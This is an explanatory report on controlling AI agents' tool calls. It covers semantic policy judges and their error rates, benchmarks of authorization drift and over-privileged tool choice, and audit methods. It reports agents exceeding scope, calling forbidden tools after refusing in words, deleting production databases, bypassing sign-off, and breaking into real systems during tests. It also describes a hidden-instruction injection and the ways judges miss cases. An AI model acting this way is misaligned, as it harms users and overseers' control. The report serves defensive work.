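Some rules can't be checked by testing a field. For example, a rule about recipients or history can't determine whether an email discloses another customer's booking, because that depends on the email's text. Google's semantic governance policies, released as a preview by November 2026, let an administrator write rules in plain English. A language model then applies them to each proposed call without translating them into a policy language.

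The check takes place in a gateway between the agent and its model. Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview* explains that the gateway intercepts the model's reply and sends the proposed call to the judge, together with the conversation, the list of tools and the firm's rules. The judge checks whether the call fits the user's request and complies with the rules. For example, it would reject a refund of 89 dollars under a rule against automatic refunds above 75 dollars. If the call fails either test, the gateway replaces the reply with a denial and a reason, and the call never runs. The judge cannot refer a call to a supervisor, so the travel firm would have to build that step itself.

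The check against the user's request covers cases that nobody wrote a rule for. *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Google's example of a finance agent that reads a planning document with hidden instructions to delete some drafts. The firm's only rule concerns who may receive unreleased results, but the judge still blocks the deletion because the user never asked for it.

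But the judge can be wrong, and it may give different verdicts on the same call. Pogorelec quotes a Google engineer who recommends keeping other controls in place and reviewing verdicts in a trial mode before enforcing them. In that mode, which Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* calls a dry run, the judge logs its verdicts but doesn't block any calls. The judge also doesn't evaluate replies that the model streams word by word, so the agent has to run without streaming.

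Google Cloud's guide to writing the rules makes plain English somewhat less appealing, because it recommends exact numbers and the tools' own parameter names, as in a limit of 50 dollars on account credits. It warns against rules like "Don't give money back to angry shoppers outside of regular business hours", because "angry" is subjective and the hours have no time zone. The rules that a judge applies best are often those that one line of Cedar could apply without error. The judge's advantage is in applying the other rules, such as those about what an email discloses.

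In an example from the same guide, a rule requires a manager's approval before a marketing campaign starts. The user writes that a named manager has approved the budget, and the judge allows the campaign because the approval appears in the conversation. The judge cannot check whether the manager really agreed. That may be acceptable when a trusted employee is planning a campaign, but the travel firm's users are customers asking for refunds, so its approvals have to come from a system that only supervisors can write to.

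Anthropic has published error rates for the judge in auto mode, which reviews commands and other risky actions in place of a person. A quick first stage flags anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reconsiders the flagged actions. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless calls, and both stages together blocked 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted, the full system missed 17%, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had consented to.

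Anthropic also withholds some information from its judge. The judge receives the user's messages and the agent's calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might sway its decision, or tool results, which might contain an attacker's text. This is sensible for a coding agent. But the travel firm's judge needs the booking records to apply the email rule, because it has to check whose address is in the message. Those records are tool results, so they could also contain text that misleads the judge.

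### What false blocks add up to

A low error rate per call can still disrupt many tasks. If a check wrongly blocks a harmless call with probability p, and errors are independent, the share of tasks with n calls that suffer at least one false block is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a false-block rate of 2% and 30 calls, this is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%.

| False blocks per harmless call | 10 calls | 30 calls | 100 calls |
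|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% (Anthropic's two stages) | 4% | 11% | 33% |
| 2% | 18% | 45% | 87% |
| 8.5% (Anthropic's first stage alone) | 59% | 93% | Over 99% |

To keep interruptions below one in twenty 30-call tasks, the firm would need a rate of about 0.17%.

Real errors are rarely independent. A judge that misapplies a rule tends to block the same kind of call every time, which concentrates the false blocks in fewer tasks. In the extreme case, a 2% false-block rate would affect only 2% of tasks, but those tasks could never finish because every retry would fail too. Errors in fixed rules follow this pattern. A ban on all emails to hotels blocks every such email but no other calls, and the firm will learn of the problem as soon as it affects the first hotel.

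An interruption also needn't end the task. In auto mode, the agent receives the reason for a denial and looks for another way to do the work. A person takes over after three denials in a row or 20 in a session. Reasons seem to help. In LeanGuard's results, agents that received them made 719 blocked calls, compared with 983 for agents that didn't.

### Fixed rules or judgement?

The case for fixed rules is strongest where the facts are on record and a mistake would be serious. Code is predictable and fast, and its behaviour can be proved. Uppala's proxy took a median of 1.5 milliseconds to prepare a filtered list, whereas a sample verdict on a single refund in Google's documentation used 1,859 input and output tokens. If the travel firm let a model judge apply the 200-euro limit, it would pay more for a check that sometimes compares two numbers incorrectly.

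Using a judge to check tool calls is easier to justify when the realistic alternative is a person clicking "approve". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one prompt showed a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the judge blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product, so the real gap may be smaller, but it would have to be much smaller for prompts to be the better check. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

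Code and a judge can also be combined, provided the judge can't overrule the code. Google describes its judge as an addition to access control, which can still refuse calls independently. In auto mode, a user's permission rules run before the judge, but the software ignores "allow" rules so broad that almost any command could skip the judge. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes how engineers at the self-driving company Nuro forbid the most dangerous commands outright and let the judge decide within those limits. ActGov instead uses a model to establish the facts and code to decide, which suits a rule whose logic is clear but whose facts have to be extracted from text.

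The travel firm can enforce most of its rule with code in the payment system and the host. It should use a judge only to check the wording of emails and replies, after a few weeks in trial mode to count the judge's mistakes. Leaving other calls out of its review reduces interruptions, because n in the formula counts only the calls the judge reviews. At a 2% false-block rate, a judge that reviews three calls in a 30-call task interrupts about 6% of such tasks, compared with about 45% if it reviews all 30 calls.

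## How agents exceed their authority within a task

Authorization drift occurs when an agent oversteps its authority within a task with no attacker involved. For example, a customer asks the travel firm's agent to email her the dates of her Lisbon trip. This takes one lookup and one email, but the agent might also open her earlier trips to make the email more personal, or refund 30 euros because she mentioned a delayed flight. Nobody asked for either action, and both calls could pass the firm's checks.

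Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, write the agent's boundary as a list of four things:

B = (D, T, S, H)

D is the data the agent may read, T the tools it may use, S the scope of the task and H how long it may work. A run drifts if at least one action the agent takes in pursuit of the user's goal crosses the boundary.

| Dimension | What the boundary limits | How the travel firm's agent could cross it |
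|---|---|---|
| Data | What the agent reads | It opens the customer's earlier trips |
| Tool | Which tools it uses, and for what | It issues a refund, though she only asked for dates |
| Scope | Whom and what the task affects | It also emails the friend who is travelling with her |
| Time | How long the work goes on | It schedules another email for the week before departure |

Drift differs from prompt injection because nobody has planted instructions for the agent to follow. It also differs from permissions that were too broad at the start, because drift is something the agent does. Broad permissions do give the agent more room to drift. The GitHub token that Parkinson and colleagues describe is too broad from the moment the user creates it, whether or not the agent ever uses the excess. Much excess does go unused, and they cite an analysis in which cloud identities used only 1% of their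 permissions.

### The Authorization Drift Benchmark

Cao and colleagues built 648 tasks in seven fields, such as finance and IT. Each task has a way to finish within bounds and several tempting ways to overstep, usually six. In one, a user asks for a poll to schedule a planning meeting. The agent should close the poll once four people have voted and tell the user the winning time. It needs only three calls, to create the poll, read the results and close it. The agent also has tools for other actions, such as reading the voters' profiles and sending calendar invitations, but using them counts as drift.

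The simulated tools' results include hints, such as a field named `calendar_invite_recommended`. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed the task and took three extra actions, including sending invitations and saving a summary. It listed both in its closing message and also offered to post to Slack.

Software detects drift by comparing each call with a list of forbidden calls for that task. A language model separately judges whether the agent finished the job. The drift rate is the share of runs with at least one forbidden call, and the compliant success rate is the share in which the agent finished the job without any. Out of every 100 runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6, the results were roughly:

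| | Stayed within bounds | Drifted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished the task | 40 | 52 | 92 |
| Did not finish | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 43 | 57 | 100 |

Its drift rate was therefore 57% and its compliant success rate 40%. A test that counted only finished tasks would have scored it at 92%.

The evaluation covered 13 models and 25,207 runs. The six most capable models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five Qwen models, each finished more than 90% of tasks and drifted in 43% to 61% of runs. Llama 4 Maverick drifted in only 3% of runs but finished only 27% of tasks. Stronger models than those tested were available by the time the benchmark appeared in November 2026.

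Reading too much data was the most common kind of drift. It occurred in 45% of Claude's runs, compared with 13% to 15% for each of the other three kinds. It also tended to come early in a run, while scope and time drift came later. For the three models that drifted most, a task that had produced drift once did so in about 85% of attempts.

Most of this drift seems to have been avoidable. Eight models attempted each task up to four times, and on 86% of the 644 tasks analysed, at least one run finished the task without drifting. The models never finished 54 of the remaining tasks, and finished the other 35 only by drifting. The 86% figure is a lenient measure, though, because it requires only one run without drift in as many as 32 attempts. On the average task, 34% of runs finished without drifting.

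### A test designed to tempt

Cao and colleagues built the benchmark to produce drift and call it a stress test, so these rates don't estimate how often agents drift in ordinary use. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the tasks, and two other models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Llama 3.3 70B, attempted each one four times. A task passed automatically if at least one of the eight attempts made the required calls and at least two drifted. Claude then revised the tasks that failed, with instructions to strengthen hints that agents had ignored and to add a vague quality requirement if the request gave agents too little reason to look further. About half the tasks never passed automatically and went to human review.

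Priya's request includes a vague requirement of this kind, that the follow-up feel "appropriate given the team's familiarity with each other". In 84% of the runs that drifted on her task, the agent read the voters' profiles. This was the most common violation, but it is also a fairly sensible way to find out how well they know each other.

The two models with the highest drift rates, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B at 61% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 57%, both helped build the test. This may have inflated their rates, because Claude wrote the hints and the filter favoured tasks that tempted this Qwen model. But it can't fully explain the drift, since the other four Qwen models did not help build the test and still drifted in 43% to 55% of runs.

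Some boundaries are also unwritten professional norms. A human auditor checked 20 tasks and found no explicit prohibition in any of the requests. Many assistants would send calendar invitations after scheduling a meeting, and some bosses would be annoyed if they didn't. If Priya's employer objects, the agent has departed from the required policy, even though it had no specified policy to read.

The auditor found a feasible compliant path in 14 of the 20 tasks (70%), though with so few tasks the true share could be anywhere from about 50% to 85%. One unnecessary step in the intended path was enough to fail a task, so agents may have been able to avoid drifting even on tasks that failed. The clean runs on 86% of tasks are better evidence that agents had a choice. But the auditor also found faulty success criteria in six tasks, and only 12 of the 20 passed every check, so small differences between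 models don't mean much.

Cao and colleagues emphasise that more capable models drifted more, with a correlation of 0.86 between finishing tasks and drifting across the 13 models. Part of the reason is that an agent that gives up early has little chance to overstep. When they accounted for model family and field, successful runs were not detectably more likely to drift than failed ones. The Qwen models also finished tasks at nearly the same rate, even though their drift rates differed by 17 percentage points. The benchmark shows that capability doesn't prevent drift, but it is weak evidence that capability causes it.

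An agent may drift less simply because it no longer works properly. When Cao and colleagues ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in a framework that separates planning from execution, its drift rate fell from 61% to 8%, but the share of tasks it finished fell from 93% to 24%.

### Is the model or the deployment to blame?

*Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026) concludes that compliance depends on deployment practice, not model capability. The study simulates a Hong Kong asset management firm with 38 staff, whose agent sends quarterly updates to clients. The agent may write only to current clients who are professional investors and have consented to marketing. In the main data set, 14 of 415 contacts qualify. A manager then sends six increasingly unhappy messages about the small number of recipients, including a demand for "a serious number by end of day". None permits the agent to contact anyone else.

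One version of the system prompt stated the three conditions, and the other said only that the agent helped with client communications and quarterly reporting. The agent wrote to ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs when the prompt stated the conditions and in 13 of 15 when it didn't, including one run in which it reached 220 people. The paper's abstract gives the lower figure as 2 of 15, but that comes from runs with only three messages from the manager, so 4 is the fair figure to compare with 13. A difference this large is very unlikely to be chance, even with so few runs.

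The breach rate also depends on what the researcher counts as a breach. In all 15 runs with the conditions stated, the agent made at least one search that dropped a condition, and some searches returned as many as 213 ineligible contacts. The agent usually didn't email them. Counting emails gives a breach rate of 27%, while counting searches, as Cao and colleagues' definition of data drift suggests, gives 100%.

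The experiment supports the claim about deployment but hardly tests the claim about capability. All the main runs used one model, deepseek-chat. Two more used GPT-4o, only with the vague prompt, and both hit a step limit. A study that keeps the model fixed can't show that the choice of model matters less than deployment. Voroshilov also never tried the vague prompt without pressure from the manager, so the 13 breaches reflect both the prompt and the pressure. Voroshilov has a commercial interest in advising firms on AI governance and developed the controls that the paper recommends.

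Those controls worked well in this one setting. Voroshilov combined four of them: a purpose repeated at every turn, a contact search that refused ineligible groups, a log, and a check before each email. With all four, the agent never contacted anyone ineligible, and it reached all 14 eligible clients in 13 of 15 runs. With only the log and the final check, the agent tried to write to ineligible people 2 to 12 times per run, and the check blocked every attempt. Voroshilov says each control is sufficient on its own, but did not test the restricted search alone.

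The two studies don't really conflict, because Cao and colleagues mainly compared models, while Voroshilov compared deployments of one model. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied both. The researchers gave four coding products 500 harmless tasks that contained traps. In one task, the user asks for a quick tidy-up of a folder that holds the only copy of some production credentials.

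Deleting the paragraph that stated what the user had authorised raised Claude Code's rate of out-of-scope actions from 0% to 17.1% on matched tasks. The product around the model had a larger effect, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepping in 1.1% of runs in one product and 27.7% in another. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, had the lowest rates, from 0.2% to 4.5% depending on the model. Changing the model within one product changed the rate by up to 15.9 points.

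These rates don't estimate ordinary use either, because Qu and colleagues included only tasks on which a careless agent would fall into more traps than a careful one. In *SNARE* (2026), a related benchmark for coding agents, 19.5% of harmless tasks triggered overeager behaviour. A firm deploying agents can still prevent many violations with little effort by writing down the scope, but the 4 breaches in Voroshilov's 15 runs show that this doesn't prevent all of them.

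### Choosing a more powerful tool than the task needs

An agent can also overreach by choosing badly among tools it has permission to use. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduced ToolPrivBench, a benchmark of 544 scenarios with six tools each. In one scenario, the agent must change an employee's manager in the company's records. Three of the tools can do this through the normal HR process, and the other three can do it with far more power, for example by writing directly to the employee database. The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, such as a service being down for maintenance.

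In more than 30% of scenarios, six of the 11 models each used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones. Qwen3-8B did so in 65%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Errors made this more likely. GPT-5.2 picked a powerful tool straight away in 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after two in 35.

This measure is lenient because it does not count the use of a powerful tool after the agent has tried each ordinary one once, even though every ordinary tool would have worked on a second attempt. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the scenarios on eight models and counted every use of a powerful tool. Kimi K2.5's rate was 18.0% on the original measure and 87.3% on theirs. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rates were 1.5% and 7.9%, but it completed only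 20% of the tasks. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors.

The same Claude model, however, drifted in 57% of runs on the Authorization Drift Benchmark, probably because a tool called `admin_force_hierarchy_change` looks dangerous, while reading one more record looks like diligence. The weakest performers also differ between the two tests. Small models had the highest rates on ToolPrivBench, so more capable models do not consistently overreach more.

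Parkinson and colleagues also tried labelling each tool with its level of privilege. In most models, this mainly delayed the use of a powerful tool until the ordinary ones had failed. Labels worked better when combined with an instruction to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry at the same level. With both, Qwen3.5-397B completed 51% of tasks without a powerful tool, up from 19%.

General safety training does not reliably stop agents from exceeding their authority. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, it cut a Qwen model's score for harmful behaviour from 42% to 7%, but the model's use of needlessly powerful tools rose from 50% to 61%. Training that directly targets least privilege does better. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small model this way and cut excess-authority events from 4.56% to 0.79% of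 test runs. They created both the training and test tasks themselves and reported the best of three training attempts. They recommend keeping permission gates and sandboxes as well.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Reading an agent's replies is a poor way to check what it did. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, gave seven older models file tools and asked each to delete a patient's record "just for fun". Six refused in words, but four of those six (DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5) used the tools anyway. In one run, the agent called the deletion unethical and illegal, read the patient file several times, and then tried to run code that would remove the record.

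This is a small pilot, with one run of the malicious task per model. It counts any tool call on that task as a failure, even if the agent only read the file. Yu and colleagues also replayed the recorded failures through a check on tool calls, which flagged every failure before the agent changed any data. But the check reused the code that had scored the runs, so this is weak evidence of how well it would handle new cases.

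Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, ran a larger test with 2,304 prompts and five open models. They presented each harmful request once as ordinary chat and again with tools available. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the requests it refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call in the ordinary tool version. The two versions were separate runs with different wording, so the result shows that refusal in chat is a poor guide to behaviour with tools, but it doesn't show a model refusing and acting in the same run.

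*Mind the GAP* (2026) defines the gap as a refusal in text accompanied by a forbidden tool call. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports models that decline a request in words after already making the call. Suppose the travel firm had no gate on refunds, and its agent called `issue_refund` for 250 euros, then told the customer that a supervisor had to approve it. A manager who read only the chat would think the agent had followed the rule, but the payment log would show that the money had been sent.

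In these experiments the user asked for the forbidden action, so they don't strictly measure authorization drift. But a firm that audits conversations could miss drift in the same way.

### Which failures would a correct policy stop?

Drift means crossing the required boundary, so an enforced policy that decided every case correctly would stop all of it. Real checks rarely have enough information to do that. They usually have information about which tools the agent may use, but not about what the current task needs.

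| What the agent does | Would a sound check on tool calls stop it? |
|---|---|
| Refuses a 250-euro refund in words, then requests it | Yes, because the check reads the call and ignores the reply |
| Searches for clients who never consented to marketing | Yes, if the search tool accepts only eligible groups |
| Emails the customer's friend | Yes, if the rule allows email only to the customer |
| Opens the customer's earlier trips | Usually not, because other tasks need them |
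| Issues a 30-euro refund that nobody requested | No, because it is under the limit |
| Uses a powerful tool when a weaker one would do | No, if the firm permits both |

The firm's permissions allow the last three actions. Parkinson and colleagues point out that enforcement limits what an agent may do, but the agent can still pick an unnecessarily powerful tool within those limits. To stop these actions, the firm has to make permissions depend on the task, as Noyan's classifier does, or compare each call with the user's request, as Google's judge does, though both the classifier and the judge make mistakes. It can also remove a powerful tool if a weaker one covers every task.

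For the Lisbon request, the travel firm could make `look_up_booking` return only the trip that the customer has selected on the website, and have the host offer `issue_refund` only after she files a refund request. The agent then couldn't browse her earlier trips or issue a 30-euro refund she hadn't requested. But if she asked for the same hotel as last year, the agent couldn't look it up unless she selected the old trip.

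## How policy and system grow apart over months, and how the gap is found

In April, the travel firm gives its customer-service agent a fourth tool, `issue_voucher`, to offer a small credit when an airport transfer runs late. The firm leaves the refund rule unchanged. In June, a customer asks for 400 euros back. The agent tells her that a supervisor has to approve a refund of that size and offers her a 400-euro voucher that she can have immediately, which she accepts.

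The agent followed the written rule, and every check worked as designed. But the firm had never decided whether vouchers count towards the 200-euro limit, and its managers agreed afterwards that they do. Unlike authorization drift, which happens within a task, this gap opened between tasks because the firm changed the system but not the policy.

### How a rule falls behind

The policy's default matters a lot when a new tool is added. Cedar denies any action that no rule permits, so the first voucher would fail and a developer would have to add a rule permitting the tool. That rule would probably set no limit, because the developer's job is to get vouchers working. Under a policy that allows by default, vouchers work from the first day and nobody opens the policy file. Denying by default forces someone to look at the rules, though that person may still not ask what the refund limit was for.

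Permissions accumulate because people notice a missing one within minutes but may never notice an extra one. Agents also acquire permissions indirectly. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, inherited an AWS engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug in December 2025, which let it bypass the two-person sign-off that AWS normally requires for changes to live systems. Kiro decided to delete and recreate the environment, and an AWS service in mainland China went offline for about 13 hours. In another case in the paper, a coding agent had a token issued for managing domain names that also gave it authority over the live systems of a company called PocketOS. The agent used the token to delete the company's production database and backups in about nine seconds. In both cases, people had granted the access for a narrower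 purpose.

Temporary exceptions become permanent in much the same way. The travel firm allows a 500-euro refund limit during an airline strike. If software enforces the exception's expiry date, the old limit returns automatically. Otherwise somebody has to remember to restore it. Access can also continue after the owner has acted to end it. According to Wang and colleagues, Microsoft Copilot kept returning cached content from more than 20,000 GitHub repositories after their owners had deleted them or made them private.

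A supplier can also change a tool after the firm has approved it, a threat that Shen and colleagues list as a "rug pull". MCP doesn't require any check that a server and its tool descriptions are still the ones the firm approved, because hosts identify a server only by its address or file path. An innocent update can do as much damage as a malicious one. The travel firm's email rule compares the `to` field with the customer's address. If the email provider adds an optional `cc` field, the rule still passes all its old tests, but the agent can now copy in anybody. Shen and colleagues recommend signing tool descriptions, which would let a host notice a change and hold the tool for review. A signature wouldn't reveal a change in what the server does if the description stayed the same.

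Updating the model can open a gap between policy and system even when the tools and rules stay the same. In Kang and colleagues' tests, the same guards improved GPT 5.4's results and worsened Claude Sonnet 4.6's, so checks that a firm has tuned on one model may not suit the next. A gap may also have gone unnoticed under the old model. If that model never offered vouchers in place of refunds, the firm had no incident to learn from until a new model did.

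Other agents run without the firm's knowledge. An employee in the hotel team might connect an assistant to her work mailbox with her own login so that it can answer partner hotels overnight. That assistant doesn't use the firm's `send_email` tool or its gateway, so none of the firm's checks apply to it. It also won't be on the firm's list of agents, so any audit that starts from the list will miss it.

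### How much authority goes unused?

The figures on excess permissions that Parkinson and colleagues cite mostly concern older software. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) studied software closer to agents in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*. They scanned the code of 2,562 MCP servers for calls to sensitive functions and found network functions in 1,438, functions that control the operating system in 1,237, and file functions in 613.

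| Finding | What it concerns | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Identities used 1% of their permissions | Cloud accounts (older software) | Permissions that nobody used |
| 99.8% of 447,000 workflows had excess permissions | Automation on GitHub (older software) | Permissions beyond what the workflow needed |
| 56% of servers call network functions and 48% call system functions | MCP servers, which agents use | What the code can reach |
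| 6 of 11 models chose a needlessly powerful tool in over 30% of scenarios | Agents in simulated tasks | What agents choose, not what they hold |

None of these figures measures the share of permissions that deployed agents leave unused. The scan of MCP servers is the easiest to misread, because a high count doesn't mean that the permissions are excessive. A server that fetches the weather, for example, has to call network functions. The case that agents hold far more authority than they need therefore rests largely on an analogy with older software, which is a good one because agents often run on the same accounts and tokens.

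A firm can shrink this excess by making permissions expire. In Parkinson and colleagues' proposal, "elastic least privilege", an agent starts with a small set of permissions and may request more within bounds that its owner has set. Each extra permission is a lease that ends automatically, and the agent pays for it from a budget that refills over time. They suggest weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, multiplied by a factor that rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination:

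s = 1 / (1 − φ)

Here φ is the share of the forbidden combination that the session already includes. The main example forbids combining untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel to the outside. The factor is 1.5 for an agent with one of the three and 3 for an agent with two, and the system always refuses the third. If the agent keeps needing the same extra permission, the system prompts the owner to decide whether to make it permanent, so permanent permissions grow only with the owner's approval.

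The proposal suits the strike exception because the higher limit would lapse. It is harder to apply to the forbidden combination, because the travel firm's agent reads messages from strangers, opens bookings and sends email, and needs to do all three in nearly every conversation. The firm would have to split the work between agents or relax the restriction. Parkinson and colleagues present the idea with a worked example but leave open how well it would work in practice.

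### What incident records and simulations can show

Wang and colleagues started with 3,754 records from two public databases of AI incidents and kept 695 in which an agent failed somebody who used or encountered it. They sorted these into 12 overlapping categories, three of which relate to policy gaps. An agent went beyond what the user had asked in 261 cases, its behaviour drifted over repeated use in 56, and authority granted for one purpose spread to others in 44.

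Wang and colleagues define an agent broadly enough to include chatbots. In 43 of the 56 drift cases, the user took part at every step, as with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users steered into racist abuse within 16 hours. Among agents that worked more independently, there were 13 cases of drift and 28 of spreading authority. They also warn that their counts cover only what became public and don't measure how often agents fail. A deleted database is more likely to make the news than a travel firm giving away too many vouchers. They checked 280 of the 2,775 records their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the collection, which suggests that the search missed roughly 230 public cases in all.

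The collection is still good evidence that these failures happen outside the laboratory. All 23 missed cases fitted the existing categories. But the collection can't show whether slow divergence is common or getting worse, because nobody knows how many agents ran without incident. Wang and colleagues also list "accumulated uneventful operation" among things people mistake for a safeguard.

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) tried to measure gradual change by simulating 847 workflows, with histories representing 3 to 18 months of use. Its index compares an agent's behaviour with its first 20 interactions, using 12 measures that include the wording of answers, the order of tool calls, agreement with other agents and how often a person has to step in. Drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions. Drifted workflows succeeded at 50.6% of tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable ones.

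These numbers are projections from the simulation's assumptions, since no deployed agent took part. Some of the results are also circular, because Rath sorted workflows into drifting and stable ones with an index that includes human interventions and agreement between agents, then reported that the drifting ones had about three times as many interventions and six times as many conflicts. The index also measures change, not disobedience. It would rate an agent as stable if it had offered oversized vouchers from its first day, and as drifting if it had stopped doing so after a correction.

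The travel firm could still use one easy and useful part of the idea, which is to count how often its agent calls each tool every week. If the agent went from issuing vouchers in 2% of conversations to 15% after a model update, the firm should find out why.

### Told that there was no internet

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in the company's own safety tests where models had far more access than their prompts stated. In each test, a model had to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompts described the exercise as a simulation and said the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environments connected to the internet, and the models broke into the systems of real organisations.

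Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the mismatch to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the environments. The earliest known incident dates from January 2026, but neither company noticed the problem until July, when Anthropic reviewed its tests after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had still not detected the intrusions.

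Anthropic wanted the models to stay away from outside systems, but no prompt told them to. The prompts described the network incorrectly and didn't specify which systems were in scope. The configuration was supposed to make a prohibition unnecessary, so when it failed, there was no prohibition to back it up. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on this single layer of defence. It says test partners should now verify the isolation before every evaluation, monitor runs in real time, and phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims about the environment.

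The wording seems to matter. When Anthropic reran parts of one model's transcript with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. Another model, Claude Mythos 5, carried on despite stronger hints that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning about such evidence was biased, so the false prompt only partly explains their behaviour. The models in these tests had orders to attack something and ran without the usual safeguards, so the results don't indicate how often an ordinary business agent would do anything similar.

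Suppose the travel firm's prompt tells the agent "You cannot issue refunds above 200 euros" and the check on refunds later breaks. The agent may then take a successful 300-euro refund as a sign that the refund was allowed. "Do not issue refunds above 200 euros without approval" remains a clear instruction even when the check is broken. The firm should also repeat its dummy-booking test after every change to the system, because a configuration file shows only what somebody intended the system to do.

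### Inventories, logs and replay

A firm can find some gaps by comparing lists. The travel firm needs an inventory of every agent, with its owner, its credentials and its tools, taken from the running system and not from design documents. Subtracting the tools that a rule names from the tools an agent can call gives the tools that nobody has considered:

{look_up_booking, issue_refund, send_email, issue_voucher} − {look_up_booking, issue_refund, send_email} = {issue_voucher}

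Comparing the permissions a credential holds with those the agent has used in the past few months similarly identifies candidates for removal. Someone still has to review them, because the firm may need some of them only during a strike. Neither comparison would find the new `cc` field, since the tool's name is unchanged, so the inventory should also record each tool's parameters and description.

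Inventories are rarely complete. Anthropic's first review in July covered 141,006 test runs in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, but missed some others that had access. In August the company widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to cybersecurity. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Few firms could search on that scale, but small ones can use the same method. The travel firm can check its payment ledger and outgoing mail for payments and messages that match no logged tool call, which would expose an agent that nobody registered.

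To judge an old decision, an auditor needs to know which rule applied when the agent acted. A useful log entry therefore includes the version of the policy, along with the versions of the tool and the model and the facts available to the check:

```
{ "time": "2026-06-20T14:05", "agent": "customer-service",
  "model": "model-v7", "tool": "issue_refund", "tool_version": "2.1",
  "input": { "booking": "PT11", "amount": 450 },
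  "facts": { "paid_on_trip": 0 },
  "policy_version": 4, "decision": "allow" }
```

If version 4 was the strike exception, this refund was allowed. Without the version number, the refund looks like a violation, and a reviewer could miss a real violation if the exception was still running by mistake in September.

Such a log also lets the firm replay old calls against a new rule before it takes effect. Suppose the firm drafts version 5, which sends any payment to a supervisor if it brings the total of refunds and vouchers on a trip above 200 euros. A replay might produce this:

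| Logged call | Policy version then | Decision then | Decision under version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund of 180 euros, trip LX42 | 3 | Allow | Allow |
| Voucher of 120 euros, trip LX42 | 3 | Allow | Ask, because the trip's total is 300 euros |
| Refund of 250 euros, trip RM17 | 3 | Ask | Ask |
| Voucher of 400 euros, trip BC08 | 3 | Allow | Ask |
| Refund of 450 euros, trip PT11 | 4 (strike) | Allow | Ask |

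The second and fourth rows show the gap that opened in April. The last row shows that version 5 needs its own exception for strikes. A replay can also reveal a rule that blocks too much, as it did with the telecom rule that Yu and colleagues' system mistranslated.

Replay has two limits. It can test a rule only on facts that were logged, so if the voucher tool didn't record the booking number, the firm can't compute the totals. It also can't show what would have happened after a different decision. If the system had asked a supervisor about the 120-euro voucher, the agent might have offered 20 euros instead, and the later calls in the log would never have occurred. The firm has to write tests for situations that haven't arisen yet.

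### Tests generated from the requirement

Hand-written tests go out of date for the same reasons rules do. ASSERT, an open-source tool that Microsoft released in June 2026, generates tests from a requirement written in ordinary language. According to Microsoft's *Turn specs into evals for any agent with ASSERT*, a language model first expands the requirement into a list of permitted and forbidden behaviours, which people can edit. ASSERT then creates test conversations that vary in, for example, the task, the type of user and the available tools. It runs them on the agent, records the tool calls, and has a model score each run and cite the behaviour and the action that led to its verdict.

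In Microsoft's internal study of five behaviours, ASSERT's tests covered about 1.2 times as much of the intended behaviour as a simpler generator's tests. About half as many of ASSERT's tests as the simpler generator's failed to distinguish between models because every model behaved the same way. ASSERT's judges typically agreed with human reviewers in 80% to 90% of cases, while the reviewers agreed with one another in about 90%. Microsoft cautions that vague requirements produce vague tests and that passing the tests doesn't certify compliance.

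ASSERT could therefore easily miss the travel firm's vouchers. The firm's written rule mentions refunds, so the generated tests will mostly be about refunds. A requirement that describes the outcome would work better, for example "A supervisor must approve anything that brings the value returned on one trip above 200 euros." Tests generated from that requirement could cover every tool that returns value to a customer, including tools the firm adds later.

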